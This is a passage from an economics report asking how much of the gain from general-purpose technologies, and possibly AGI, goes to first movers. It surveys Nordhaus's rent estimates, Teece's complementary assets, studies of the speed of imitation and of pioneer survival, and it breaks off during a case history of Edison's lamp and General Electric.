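# Whether First Movers Capture the Rents of General-Purpose Technologies

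## What a first mover gains and how long it lasts

A general-purpose technology is one that most of the economy uses, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions in the sectors using it. Steam power, electricity, railways and the internet are the usual examples. Each produced very large gains, but the firms that first sold it and the countries that first adopted it did not necessarily keep a large share of those gains. Users benefited from lower prices and better products, imitators entered the market, and other countries bought or copied the technology.

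How much a leader keeps has become a practical question because of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do nearly all the cognitive work that people do. Suppose an international agreement asks a state not to build frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day. The state may be tempted to count the whole value of AGI as the price of signing. If somebody else builds AGI anyway, that is the wrong sum, because the state can still buy AI services or develop its own systems later. What it gives up is the difference between leading and being a follower or a buyer. That difference can include more than lost profit, since a buyer may get the technology late, on bad terms, or not at all if the leader refuses to sell. (If every state abstains, nobody leads, and what they all lose is time.)

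People disagree about whether AGI would follow the older pattern, in which rivals imitate and early leads erode, or would let a leader entrench itself permanently. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) describes this disagreement and tries to model it.

### Who leads, and in what

A first mover is the firm or country that first develops or sells a technology. Economists use "rent" to mean profit or income above the normal return for the money invested and the risk taken. The captured share is the part of the total gain from a technology that goes to its leader rather than to users, imitators or other countries.

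That last definition is harder to apply than it looks. In a handbook chapter, *First-mover/pioneer strategies* (2012), the business scholars Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery ask "first mover in what?" One firm may have the technology first, another may sell the first product, and a third may build up the market. The term usually means the first firm or firms to enter a new market with a commercial product, but then the answer depends on how one defines the market. One well-known historical study treated Xerox as a follower in copiers, while Lieberman and Montgomery count it as the pioneer of plain-paper copying.

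It is also hard to tell whether early entry causes success, because a firm's unusual skills may lead it both to enter early and to prosper. In that case, being first contributed little to its success.

Discussions of AI often fail to distinguish between leading firms, leading countries and leading military powers, though each gains something different from a lead. A firm gains its rent. A country gains its firms' rents, minus the share that belongs to foreign shareholders, along with the wages and taxes from production and everything its own users gain. So a firm can fail while its country does well. MITS, the American company that introduced the first personal computer, the Altair, had a burst of sales and then declined, but other American firms, including Apple and IBM, took over the market.

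David Teece, an economist at Berkeley, argued in *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation* that when American multinationals could not keep competitive factories at home, returns to American labour fell, while shareholders and top managers probably did at least as well as before.

A military lead is valuable because it lets the holder make others do things or stop them from doing things, so even a state with no interest in selling AI might want one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. Evidence that inventors earn modest profits will not much reassure a state that fears a rival will gain such an advantage. Most of the evidence on general-purpose technologies concerns firms and countries, and it bears on the military question only indirectly.

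### What makes a lead pay, and what wears it away

In the 1970s and early 1980s, business schools and consultants taught that companies should be first to market, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs* (2026). In *First-Mover Advantages* (1988), Lieberman and Montgomery surveyed the research behind this advice and identified three possible ways that going first could benefit a company: technological leadership, pre-emption of scarce assets, and buyers' switching costs. Fosfuri, Lanzolla and Suarez describe this as the most widely accepted classification in *Entry-timing strategies* (2013).

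Technological leadership comes from patents, secrecy and the learning curve. When costs fall with experience, a firm that starts earlier will be further down the curve than its rivals on any given date. A leader can also use its early profits to fund its next lead. Samsung entered successive generations of computer memory chips first, earned high profits early in each generation while it had little competition, and put the money into the next one.

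However, Fosfuri and colleagues draw on several later studies to show that this mechanism is weaker where technology changes fast. An early entrant is soon tied to an older version of the technology, while latecomers build on the newer one. Samsung had to be early repeatedly to stay ahead.

Pre-emption means getting to something scarce before anyone else does, such as a raw material, a good site, a distribution channel or a place in the customer's mind. Much of the talk about racing for chips and electricity relies on similar reasoning. Lieberman later judged, in the encyclopedia entry *First mover advantage* (2010), that pre-emption seldom gives a large advantage in practice.

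Switching costs are whatever a customer must spend or lose to change supplier. They arise when staff have learned one system, the company has bought software to fit it, or a contract or loyalty scheme penalises leaving. A later entrant must offer enough to cover these costs to win the customer.

Ten years after their first survey, Lieberman and Montgomery added network effects, which make a product more valuable to each user as more people use it. Network effects favour the firm with the largest user base, which need not be the first mover. The American broadcaster CBS had an early colour television system, but its sets could not receive existing black-and-white programmes, and existing sets could not receive its colour broadcasts, so the existing network put CBS at a disadvantage. Colour television took off only when RCA introduced a compatible system.

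Coming later also has advantages, which Lieberman and Montgomery think are often more powerful than those of moving first. Followers free-ride on the pioneer's spending to educate buyers, build infrastructure and do basic research, and much of the pioneer's knowledge reaches them through departing staff, publications and reverse engineering. Followers can also wait for uncertainty to resolve. In many industries, firms try very different designs until the market settles on one, and a company that enters at about that time avoids paying for the failed designs.

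Meanwhile the incumbent grows slow to respond, because it has money sunk in old equipment and hesitates to launch a product that would take sales from its existing one. Sometimes it fails to see the threat. American Viscose, a leader in rayon, did not recognise that polyester could replace rayon.

The rayon case shows why protection against copying is not enough to preserve a lead. A patent or a secret slows imitation, but a rival with a better substitute doesn't need to imitate. The decay rate, the yearly rate at which the captured share shrinks, therefore has to account for imitation, substitution and patent expiry.

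Lieberman told UCLA Anderson Review that "on balance, first-movers don't do well", but that being first is better in some circumstances. He has surveyed and critiqued the research but has never published an empirical study of his own on the subject, and he thinks some of its questions may be unanswerable.

### Why the inventor's partners and rivals often earn more

In *Profiting from technological innovation* (1986), Teece asked who makes the money from an invention when the inventor does not. His answer centres on complementary assets, which are the things a firm needs besides the invention to profit from it, such as factories, distribution and servicing. For AI, they include chips, data and skilled staff.

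Teece starts with how easily others can copy an invention. Where copying is hard, the inventor has time to arrange whatever else is needed to profit from it. Universal Oil Products, for example, developed refining processes and licensed them to the petroleum industry without needing to own refineries. But Teece thinks strong protection is the exception. Competitors can invent around many patents at modest cost, and a trade secret survives only if a firm can sell the product without revealing how it works. He contrasts the formula for Coca-Cola syrup, which is easy to protect, with the simplex algorithm, a mathematical method for solving planning problems, which is almost impossible to protect.

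If copying is easy, the inventor may not suffer much early on, because rivals are still competing over what the product should look like and nobody is producing on a large scale. Once one design wins, firms compete on price and volume. They all have roughly the same knowledge by then, so it earns them little, but not all of them have the necessary plant, sales force or service network. Owners of these assets can set the terms if the assets are specialised to the product and in short supply, but they gain no special power if the assets are generic, meaning that anyone can rent or build them. Teece reasons that all the profit could go to incumbents in the rare extreme where they have a complete monopoly over the specialised assets and the invention has no protection.

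His main example is the CAT scanner, which builds up cross-sectional images of the body from X-rays. The British company EMI developed it from its engineer Godfrey Hounsfield's work and brought it to the United States in 1973. The machine was far more sophisticated than hospitals' usual equipment, so buyers needed training, support and servicing. EMI was slow to see how much this mattered. General Electric and a smaller company, Technicare, already sold medical equipment and had the staff to service it. They could also take a scanner apart and copy its essential features.

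General Electric began taking orders in 1976. By 1978 EMI had lost first place to Technicare, which General Electric soon overtook. Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize for the invention in 1979, the same year that the collapse of EMI's scanner business forced the company to accept a rescue by another firm. EMI still received royalties, but the largest share of the profit had gone to other companies.

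Regulation slightly complicates the case. In 1977 the American government began requiring approval for expensive hospital equipment, which cut the market severely just as competition arrived. But the requirement does not explain why General Electric prospered in the same shrunken market, which Teece's account explains better.

He applied the same reasoning to countries. RCA was chiefly responsible for colour television, but RCA and its American licensees could not match foreign manufacturers on cost, which is one reason American producers did not get the largest share of the profits. Governments can also use complementary assets deliberately, by refusing to let a foreign innovator own local factories or distribution, which can push it into licensing the technology to domestic firms. How much a country gains depends on what it has to offer. The cheapest place in the world to manufacture can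 claim a share of profits on worldwide sales, while a country that offers only its own market can only change the division of profits on sales made there.

The rent a state would lose by forgoing frontier AI therefore depends partly on what else it owns. A state that stopped building the most capable models would still keep some of the rent, perhaps a good deal of it, if it made the chips or equipment that every developer needs. Without something scarce to offer, it would be an ordinary customer.

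Teece accepted that inventors can win. His later paper, *Profiting from innovation in the digital economy* (2018), cites Intel, which invented the microprocessor and still had a leading position in it more than 30 years later. Inventors can keep their position by continuing to improve the product or by controlling the assets that go with it.

### Where the gain from a general-purpose technology arises

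A CAT scanner is one product with one kind of buyer. The inventor of a general-purpose technology faces an additional difficulty because much of the gain arises in other people's businesses.

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave the standard definition of a general-purpose technology in 1995. In Teece's summary, such a technology has three properties: many downstream sectors use it, it has room to improve, and it makes new products or processes easier to invent in those sectors. The third property does the most to limit the share of the rents that a first mover captures.

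When the laser appeared around 1960, it was of scientific interest but had no obvious application. Its uses now include supermarket checkouts, medicine and telecommunications. Inventing each use generally required knowledge that laser makers did not have. The benefit went largely to the inventors of those uses and their customers, while laser makers received the price of the lasers they sold.

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg identified business and regulatory barriers that limit a supplier's ability to charge more and so collect part of what users gain. They also found a coordination problem. When one sector adopts the technology, its purchases help pay for improvements that benefit every other sector, but no sector takes this into account, so all of them adopt too slowly and the technology improves more slowly than it could. A single large, demanding customer helps, as the US Defense Department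 did with its early purchases. Teece concludes from these barriers and spillovers that pioneers of such technologies can typically extract "only a tiny fraction of the value".

The total gain from a general-purpose technology can be very large. One historical study estimated that railways saved Britain the equivalent of between 7% and 11% of its national income in 1865. That estimate covers the whole economy, and railway shareholders could have done badly even in a year when the country gained that much.

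For countries, diffusion, the spread of a technology to other firms and countries, may matter more than invention. Researchers measure it by when firms and countries adopt the technology and how intensively they use it. A country that invents nothing but adopts a technology early and thoroughly may gain more than one that invents it but adopts it slowly.

Some of this is already true of AI. Teece noted in 2018 that much of the software for deep learning, the technique behind today's models, was open source, so making money from deep learning depended on having large amounts of good training data and a distinct product to build it into.

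The argument about downstream sectors assumes that the supplier and the users are separate parties, each with knowledge the other lacks. AGI might weaken that assumption, because an AI able to do nearly all cognitive work could also do much of the users' inventing, and its owner might compete with them in their own markets. The knowledge barrier that kept laser makers out of eye surgery would be much lower, but the owner would still need what Teece calls complementary assets, such as the factories, customers and licences in each market.

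### The leader's share as a sum

How much a leader keeps depends mostly on its initial share and how fast that share shrinks. A short formula combines the two.

Suppose a technology yields a constant gain of G a year for ever. Let r be the discount rate, the yearly rate at which future gains count for less than present ones. The whole stream is then worth G/r today. Suppose the leader's share starts at *a* and decays at a rate of *d* a year, so that after t years the leader receives a·G·e^(−dt). That stream is worth a·G/(r + d) today. Dividing the leader's stream by the whole gives the leader's share of the present value:

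**a · r / (r + d)**

The economist William Nordhaus estimated a starting share of 7% and a decay rate of 20% a year for American business. With a discount rate of 5%, the leader keeps 0.07 × 0.05 / 0.25, or 1.4% of the total. If the share never decayed, the leader would keep the full 7%, so decay removes four-fifths of the leader's gain.

A negative decay rate means that the lead grows. The formula then needs a cap, because the leader's share cannot exceed 100%. The table keeps the starting share at 7% and the discount rate at 5%, and applies the cap in the last three rows.

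| Decay rate *d* per year | What happens to the 7% share | Leader's part of the present value |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | halves in about 3.5 years | 1.4% |
| 10% | halves in about 7 years | 2.3% |
| 5% | halves in about 14 years | 3.5% |
| 0% | stays at 7% | 7% |
| −2% | reaches 100% after about 133 years | about 12% |
| −5% | reaches 100% after about 53 years | about 26% |
| −10% | reaches 100% after about 27 years | about 46% |

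As long as the lead decays, the exact rate has only a modest effect on the leader's share. Halving the decay rate from 20% to 10% raises that share by less than one percentage point. Whether *d* is positive or negative has a much larger effect.

Assuming a constant gain probably overstates how much the leader keeps, since the gains from a general-purpose technology tend to start small and grow. If they grow at a rate g, lower than r, then r − g replaces r in the formula. With growth of 3% a year and the same 7% and 20%, the leader keeps about 0.6%, because most of the gain arrives after its share has shrunk.

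A small share can still be a large sum. If a technology were worth 100 trillion dollars in present value, 1.4% of it would be 1.4 trillion dollars, enough to make firms race. The formula also applies to a country if *a* stands for the part of the gain that the country would lose by not leading, which excludes whatever its users would get regardless of who built the technology.

The argument that AGI is an exception depends on *d* being able to turn negative. One proposed cause is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. RAND calls a lead a "decisive economic advantage" if it widens through its own feedback until the follower cannot restore the balance.

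Even if a growing lead is unlikely, it may still deserve a good deal of weight. Suppose, for illustration, a 95% chance that the lead decays at 20% a year and a 5% chance that it grows at 10%. The leader's expected share of the present value is then about 3.6%, and over three-fifths of that comes from the case where the lead grows. A payoff is called fat-tailed when its extreme values are likely enough to make up much or all of its average. The typical experience of past leaders is a poor guide to the average of such a payoff.

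## Statistical studies of innovators and pioneering firms

*Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (Nordhaus 2004) is the best-known attempt to measure how much innovators keep, and it is the source of the 7% starting share and 20% decay rate. Schumpeterian profits, named after the economist Joseph Schumpeter, are the rents from innovation. Nordhaus knew of no earlier estimate of them for a whole economy. He concluded that American innovators captured about 2.2% of the total gain from new technology between 1948 and 2001.

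Other researchers have asked narrower questions, such as how soon rivals enter a new market, what it costs to copy a product, and whether the pioneer is still selling decades later. Their answers help check Nordhaus's figure, which depends on some strong assumptions.

### Nordhaus's model

In a hypothetical industry, many firms use the same technology and competition keeps the price equal to the cost, so a unit that costs $100 to make sells for $100. Then one firm finds a way to make it for $90. If the firm could keep the whole saving, it would still charge $100, and if it could keep none, the price would fall to $90. Nordhaus assumes that the firm keeps a fraction *a* of the saving. If *a* is 7%, the price falls to $90.70, so the firm earns 70 cents a unit and its customers save $9.30.

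The fraction then shrinks at the decay rate *d*, so after t years the innovator keeps a·e^(−dt) of the original saving. At 20% a year, the 70 cents falls to about 26 cents after five years and 9 cents after ten.

Most industries improve continually, so their profit at any moment is the sum of what remains from all past improvements. Suppose costs fall steadily at a rate of *h* a year, which is the industry's productivity growth. Costs t years ago were then higher than today's by a factor of e^(ht), and the improvements of that year saved h·e^(ht) for each dollar of today's cost. Innovators still keep a·e^(−dt) of that saving. Adding up all past years gives the steady profit margin, meaning rent as a fraction of cost:

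**margin = a·h / (d − h)**

The formula holds only if *d* is larger than *h*. With *a* at 7%, *d* at 20% and productivity growth of 1.3% a year, roughly the average in Nordhaus's data, the margin is about 0.5%.

### From profit margins to 2.2%

Because *a* can't be observed directly, Nordhaus inferred it by testing whether capital earned more when productivity grew faster. He used official data on the American business sector, excluding farms because land makes up so much of their capital. He measured the margin as all property income divided by total costs, and regressed it on the growth of multifactor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined). He ran eight versions of the regression, using annual figures and ten-year averages, levels and changes, and linear and non-linear equations. The estimates of *a* ranged from 5.9% to 10.4%, and he took 7% as his central value.

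Nordhaus set the decay rate at 20% in advance rather than estimating it. He considered this consistent with data on how long owners keep renewing their patents, and noted that published estimates for research and development (R&D) ranged from 10% to 25%. He also tried estimating both the decay rate and *a* from the data, but this gave negative decay rates and wildly different values of *a*. He attributed the result to the business cycle, since profits and productivity rise together in a boom with or without new inventions. The business cycle may also affect his annual estimates. It should affect the ten-year averages less, and they put *a* somewhat higher, at 9% to 10%.

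The estimates of *a* depend heavily on the assumed decay rate of 20%. At 10% they would run from 1.5% to 5.2%, and at 40% from about 14% to 21%. But total rents hardly change, averaging between 0.55% and 0.6% of output across the eight versions whichever decay rate one assumes. So the data contain some information about how much rent innovators earned in total, but almost none about whether they kept a large share briefly or a small share for a long time.

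To convert these numbers into a share of the total gain, Nordhaus assumed that the economy grows at 3% a year and discounted future profits at 10%. He reported a captured share of 2.2%, with a range of 1.3% to 3.3% across his estimates. The present-value formula gives 1.8% if *a* is 7%, and 2.2% if *a* is 8.3%, the average of the eight versions.

The 2.2% figure counts only profits above the normal return, so a company that spends a billion dollars on research and earns an ordinary return on it has captured nothing by this measure. The total gain, of which the 2.2% is a share, includes all productivity growth, even growth from knowledge that nobody could own, such as better weather forecasts. The typical owner of a patented invention therefore probably keeps more than 2.2% of its value. Nordhaus noted that drug companies seem to capture a substantial fraction of the value of new products,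 while farming has had very rapid productivity growth without high profits for farmers or the makers of their equipment.

National borders also complicate Nordhaus's figure, and the problem is serious for anyone applying it to countries. When foreigners use an American invention, American data may include the profits but not the foreign productivity gains, which makes the captured share look too large. Foreign inventions make the share look too small because they raise American productivity without raising American profits. Nordhaus could not tell which effect was stronger.

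He expected some readers to find the result implausibly low. By his estimate, rents from innovation made up only 3.8% of corporate profits over the period. He thought this helped explain why American companies, despite their inventiveness, earned an average after-tax return on capital of 5.9% a year, about equal to their cost of capital.

### The alchemist fallacy

In the late 1990s investors bid up the shares of computer, software and communications companies. Nordhaus estimated what share of productivity gains those companies would have had to capture to justify the prices. He imagined a "new economy" that made up 5% of a $10 trillion economy and whose productivity rose by 15% a year, adding about $75 billion in gains in the first year. If entrepreneurs captured most of those gains and the rents lasted, the value of their companies would have risen by about $5.8 trillion, close to the actual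 rise between 1995 and 2000. (The paper gives the captured share behind this figure as 90% in one place and half in another.) If they captured 7%, the increase would have been $410 billion.

In a revised version, *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005), Nordhaus called the investors' mistake the alchemist fallacy. An alchemist who discovers a simple way to turn lead into gold may expect to get rich at the current price, but once others learn the method, gold stops being scarce and its price collapses. Harford (2015), in *It's tough turning ideas into gold*, calls this the subtler of the alchemists' two mistakes, an error of economics rather than science.

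Nordhaus had other reasons to doubt that the technology companies would earn large rents. Information is expensive to produce but cheap to copy, and new firms were easily entering the industry and easily failing. In 2000, at the peak of the boom, three new-economy industries lost a combined $8 billion.

The argument is stronger for the sector than for any one company in it, because a few companies could have captured far more than the 7% average. The data also end in 2001, before the most successful internet companies had earned most of their profits.

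### Higher estimates, and the dispute over markups

Another line of research compares a firm's return on its R&D with the return to society. Edwin Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* describes the first such study of industrial innovations outside agriculture, which he and his colleagues published in 1977. They estimated costs and benefits for 17 innovations, most of them routine. The median return was 56% a year for society and 25% for the innovating firm. The National Science Foundation then paid two consultancies, Nathan Associates and Foster Associates, to repeat the study on 20 innovations each.

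Later economists used data on thousands of firm-years instead of individual cases. The newest estimate comes from *Allocative Efficiency and the Returns to Innovation* (Okumura, 2026), which models American public companies in 2015 and also reports earlier results by Bloom and colleagues (2013) and Lucking and colleagues (2019).

| Estimate | Return to society | Return to the firm | Firm's return as a part of society's |
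|---|---|---|---|
| Mansfield, 17 innovations | 56% | 25% | 45% |
| Nathan Associates, 20 innovations | 70% | 36% | 51% |
| Foster Associates, 20 innovations | 99% | 24% | 24% |
| Bloom and colleagues | 55.0% | 20.7% | 38% |
| Lucking and colleagues | 57.7% | 13.6% | 24% |
| Okumura | 6.24 times the firm's | – | 16% |

Okumura's figure is lower than the others mainly because of how he treats sales that an innovator takes from its rivals. Bloom and colleagues count the full value of the output rivals lose as a gain to the innovator. Okumura argues that a firm already producing at its most profitable level gains almost nothing from selling one more unit. When he applies Bloom and colleagues' method to the same economy, society's return is only 2.62 times the firm's. He also uses their estimate of the size of technology spillovers, so any error in it would affect his result.

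All of these figures are far above Nordhaus's 2.2%, but they include the normal return, which he leaves out, and they cover research that firms chose to pay for, whereas he covers all productivity growth. Mansfield's rates of return also give the most weight to the early years, when the innovator's share is largest. The table is more relevant to a company deciding whether to fund a project, while Nordhaus's figure is more useful for estimating how much of an economy's technical progress ends up as rent.

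A more direct challenge to Nordhaus comes from research on markups, the gap between a product's price and the cost of making one more unit. In *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications*, De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger (2020) estimated that the average markup of American firms rose from 21% in 1980 to 61% in recent years. The median did not change, and the increase came from the firms with the highest markups, which raised them further and gained market share. If that is right, a few companies may now be keeping much more of what they create than the postwar average suggests.

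The size of the increase is disputed. Benkard, Miller and Yurukoglu (2026), in *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications: Comment*, found that the original code had dropped 27% of the available observations, which the article did not mention. When they restored those observations and excluded finance companies, the average markup rose only from just under 30% in the mid-1980s to about 35% in 2016. They excluded finance because the database counts banks' interest income as sales but usually omits their interest costs. By 2016, this gave the mortgage company Fannie Mae an estimated markup of 2,130%.

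The original authors replied that outliers among pharmaceutical firms caused the discrepancy. Benkard and colleagues then removed the whole pharmaceutical industry and got much the same result as before, which seems a good answer. Two of the original findings still held. Business shifted towards firms with high markups, and the highest markups rose, although the rise in the top tenth was about half as large as first reported.

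Shapiro and Yurukoglu (2026) conclude in *Trends in Competition in the United States* that the evidence does not show a widespread decline in competition. Baker and Scott Morton disagree, citing several studies that found rising market power using very different methods. In *Industrial Organization and The Rise of Market Power*, Miller (2024) reviewed long-run studies of particular industries. He found that technological advances mattered a great deal and found no sign that weak antitrust enforcement had contributed.

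The markup findings that have held up suggest that the gap between the top firms and the median has widened since 1980. But a high markup does not show that a firm was a first mover, or even that it earns rent, because software and drug companies need high markups to recover their development costs.

### How fast rivals arrive

Nordhaus assumed his decay rate, but there is other evidence of how quickly leads erode. For 46 major product innovations in the United States, Agarwal and Gort (2001), in *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986*, measured the time between the first commercial sale and when later competitors began to enter. On average, the first mover had the market to itself for almost 33 years around 1900, but only 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986.

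Agarwal and Gort attribute most of the change to knowledge and skills moving more easily between firms, which reduced the first mover's cost advantage. Growing markets also contributed, presumably because a larger market has room for more sellers. With 46 products spread over a century, the average for any one period depends on only a few products. A first mover can also keep most of its sales for years after a rival enters, so entry marks only the start of erosion. Still, a fall from 33 years to 3.4 is too large to dismiss as noise, and it casts some doubt on Nordhaus's use of a single decay rate for the whole period from 1948 to 2001.

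Mansfield's work helps to explain why rivals arrive so soon. He and his colleagues asked firms in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries about 48 new products. Rivals had already imitated 34 of them, and the innovating firms estimated the cost and time of imitating the other 14. On average, imitators spent about 65% as much as the innovator and took about 70% as long. Costs varied widely, and for about half the products the imitator's cost was either under 40% of the innovator's or over 90%. For about one product in seven, copying cost at least as much as inventing, often because the innovator had specialised know-how that no patent disclosed.

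Patents often did little to hinder imitation. Firms estimated that a patent typically raised the cost of imitation by 11%, but by about 30% for prescription drugs and 7% for electronics and machinery. Rivals imitated 60% of the successful patented products within four years. Firms thought that patents had delayed the first imitator by less than a few months in about half of the cases, and by four years or more in about 15%.

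Mansfield also collected data from 100 American firms on how quickly information leaks. Rivals generally knew about a decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and had detailed information about how the new product or process worked within about a year. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* used citations to measure the same kind of flow and found longer lags between firms, 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. The two results may be compatible, because a citation appears only after the second firm has both learned of the knowledge and used it in its own work.

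These numbers are reasonably consistent. If a product took five years to develop, an imitator would need about three and a half. If it started a year after launch, when the details had leaked, it would reach the market four and a half years after the innovator. That is about a year longer than the 3.4 years that Agarwal and Gort found for recent products. A rival that started as soon as it heard of the development decision could arrive much sooner.

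None of this evidence measures how fast profits decay. A decay rate of 20% a year, which halves the innovator's share in about three and a half years, looks plausible for an industry where rivals appear within three to five years, but would be too high for a drug with a strong patent.

### What happened to the pioneers

Marketing researchers long believed that pioneers did very well. Their main evidence was PIMS, a database in which businesses described their own histories and results. Pioneers in the database had an average market share of 29%, and almost half of them led their markets. In *Pioneer Advantage*, Golder and Tellis (1993) saw two problems with these data.

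The first problem was survivorship bias. Failed companies could not fill in a questionnaire, so the average left out every pioneer that had gone out of business. The second was that businesses in PIMS could call themselves "one of the pioneers", and 52% did, including several competitors in the same market. A successful company whose early rivals have disappeared can easily come to believe it was first.

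Golder and Tellis used accounts written at the time, drawing on 450 articles and 125 books, to trace about 500 brands in 50 product categories. They looked for the first firm to sell in each category. Contemporary sources can differ sharply from later memory. In the 1960s, a financial magazine described Howard Johnson's, not McDonald's, as a pioneer of restaurant franchising and the most fabulous success among restaurant chains.

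In 14 of the 50 categories, such as soap and paint, the product was too old for anyone to identify the pioneer. In the other 36, the pioneers had fared much worse than the PIMS data suggested:

| | Pioneers | Early leaders |
|---|---|---|
| No longer selling under the original brand | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share, counting failures as zero | 10% | 28% |
| Still the market leader | 11% | 53% |

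Early leaders, the firms with the largest market share when sales began to grow quickly, entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer. In categories that began after the Second World War, the average gap was five years, and the pioneer typically led for only five years, often while sales were still small.

Golder and Tellis found that pioneers, counting those that failed, had an average market share of 10%, compared with about 30% in earlier studies. Survivorship bias accounts for about half of the difference, since the pioneers that survived averaged 19%. Golder and Tellis think most of the rest arose because earlier researchers had mistaken early leaders for pioneers.

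The same mistake can explain why people cited a list published in 1983 by the trade magazine *Advertising Age* as proof that pioneers last. Of 25 brands that led their markets in 1923, 19 still led sixty years later, but most of these brands were not pioneers. Kodak entered the camera market 49 years after the first commercial camera, and Gillette entered the razor market 27 years after its first rival. So leads can last for generations, but the firm that holds one is often not the first entrant. The list does not show how often leads last, because the magazine had chosen markets with stable leaders.

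Golder and Tellis chose their categories by judgement rather than at random. They argue that this favoured pioneers, since one group came from the *Advertising Age* list and another contained companies famous as pioneers, such as Xerox and Polaroid, though their research then reclassified both as followers. They also studied only products that caught on, and so missed pioneers in markets that failed. But the sample is small, and the 11% represents four firms out of 36.

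The comparison with early leaders is also of limited use, because Golder and Tellis identified those firms by their success, so they were bound to do better. A company that chooses to enter late cannot count on becoming one of them. It would be fairer to compare pioneers with all later entrants, most of which also failed or stayed small. With about ten brands per category, the pioneers' average share of 10% is roughly what a brand picked at random would have had. Being first may therefore have made little difference.

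Huff and Robinson (1994), in *The Impact of Leadtime and Years of Competitive Rivalry*, report better results for pioneers. In 34 categories of frequently purchased consumer goods, pioneers had a larger advantage in market share when more time passed before the next firm entered. The second entrant took more than two decades to catch up, and later entrants were still behind. However, the study covered only surviving brands, and only the kind of product where pioneers do best. Golder and Tellis found that 28% of pioneers failed in non-durable goods such as food and detergent, against 67% in durable goods such as video recorders, where technology changed faster. A longer head start therefore seems to help pioneers that survive in slow-moving markets.

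Market share is an imperfect guide to rent. Some of the failed pioneers may have made good money before they left the market, and a firm with a tiny share can be profitable. Golder and Tellis acknowledge this. They also suggest that firms might still rush to be first because market dominance, even if unlikely, may be valuable enough to make up for the risk.

### What averages can say about a very large technology

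Almost all of this evidence comes from ordinary innovations. Nordhaus derived his pricing rule for small cost reductions, most of Mansfield's cases were routine, and the Golder and Tellis categories include light beer and disposable diapers. Whether the results apply to something as large as electricity depends on how the share that innovators capture changes with the size of the innovation.

The economist Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that the owner of an invention captures a smaller share of the gain when the invention is larger. Suppose an invention cuts the cost of a $100 product to $95. Its owner can charge manufacturers a fee of almost $5 per unit, the price stays near $100, and the owner collects nearly the whole gain. If the invention cuts the cost to $10, the owner will usually earn more by letting the price fall well below $100 and selling far more units, so buyers receive part of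 the gain. Other economists added that rivals will imitate a major innovation sooner because it is worth more to them.

In *Microeconomic Policy and Technological Change*, Mansfield reports the only systematic test of these ideas that he knew of. As the ideas predicted, the gap between society's return and the firm's was wider for more important innovations and for those that rivals could copy cheaply. But the test covered only about 20 innovations, and Mansfield warned that the sample was small and old. He also cites Manuel Trajtenberg's estimate that R&D on CAT scanners returned about 270% a year to society, although EMI, which invented the scanner, had to be rescued.

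Nordhaus's formula for the profit margin gives some reason to expect the opposite. If productivity growth (*h*) is 15% a year instead of 1.3%, while the initial share of savings that innovators keep (*a*) stays at 7% and the decay rate (*d*) at 20%, the margin rises from about 0.5% of cost to 21%. The margin rises because new savings arrive almost as fast as the profits from old ones decay, and it grows without limit as *h* approaches *d*. A single leader would benefit only if it made most of the improvements itself and the decay rate did not rise with productivity growth, but Nordhaus expected decay to be much faster in such industries.

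The studies also differ in how well they could detect a rare, enormous success. Golder and Tellis count each market once, whatever its size, and so do Agarwal and Gort. If one technology in a hundred gave its first mover a permanent monopoly, a random sample of 46 technologies would have a 63% chance of containing no such case. This is why researchers who study the skew in returns to invention need much larger samples.

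Nordhaus's estimate is less vulnerable to this problem because he used totals for the whole American business sector, so any company that captured an enormous gain would have raised the total, however unusual it was. His low figure therefore suggests that even the biggest winners of 1948 to 2001 did not earn enough to make innovators' rents a large part of the gains from technology. The estimate does not rule out a new kind of winner appearing after 2001.

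## Case histories of electricity, computing and the internet

Business histories show how particular leaders kept or lost their positions, which averages across many firms do not. The histories of electricity, computing and the internet are detailed enough to establish who was first, who earned the lasting profits, how long the lead held, and what preserved or ended it. Several leads lasted for decades, far longer than Nordhaus's decay rate of 20% a year would suggest, but only about half of the firms that held those leads had been first.

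### Edison's lamp and General Electric

Thomas Edison patented his carbon-filament lamp in the United States in 1880. Others had made electric lamps before him, but his was the first to succeed commercially. *The Development and Structure of the U.S. Electric Lamp Industry* (Rogers, 1980) attributes that success partly to Edison's decision to sell a complete lighting system, with its own generator and wiring, rather than individual lamps. In 1885 Edison's companies made about three-quarters of the country's filament lamps.

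Rivals copied Edison's lamp while the patent was still in force. His company did not sue over the basic patent until 1885, and an appeals court ruled in its favour only in October 1892, when the company's market share had fallen to about 40%. Injunctions then closed several competing factories, but other firms redesigned their lamps to avoid the patent, which expired in November 1894. According to *Light Bulb*, a short history of the invention, the victory came too late to give the company a monopoly.

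Edison also stayed with direct current after alternating current had proved better. A transformer can raise the voltage of alternating current to send it over long distances and lower it again for use, so one power station can serve a much larger area. Edison's company had an option to buy the American rights to a Hungarian transformer system for $20,000 but never exercised it. George Westinghouse, who had made his name with railway brakes, put a transformer system into service in 1886 and equipped 150 stations within three years.

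In April 1892 Edison's company merged with a rival, Thomson-Houston, to form General Electric (GE), largely because so many firms held patents on parts of an electrical system that it was hard to build one without infringing some of them. Thomson-Houston's managers ran the new company. Edison had sold his manufacturing interests three years before the merger. GE nearly failed after the financial panic of 1893. Its share price fell from 115 to below 30 by early 1895, and at that point Edison's head start had not secured a lasting rent for anyone.

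Agreements between competitors helped electrical manufacturers secure rents. In 1896 GE and Westinghouse pooled most of their patents for fifteen years, excluding those on lamps. The agreement gave GE 62.5% of the business in the fields it covered and Westinghouse 37.5%, and either company owed royalties if it exceeded its share. In the same year GE and six smaller lamp makers formed an association to fix prices and allocate customers. It set a price of about 20 cents for ordinary lamps, which had been selling for 12 to 18 cents.

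| Year | Share of American lamps made by Edison's companies, later GE | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1885 | about 75% | Edison led but had not enforced his patent |
| 1892 | about 40% | Rivals had copied the lamp |
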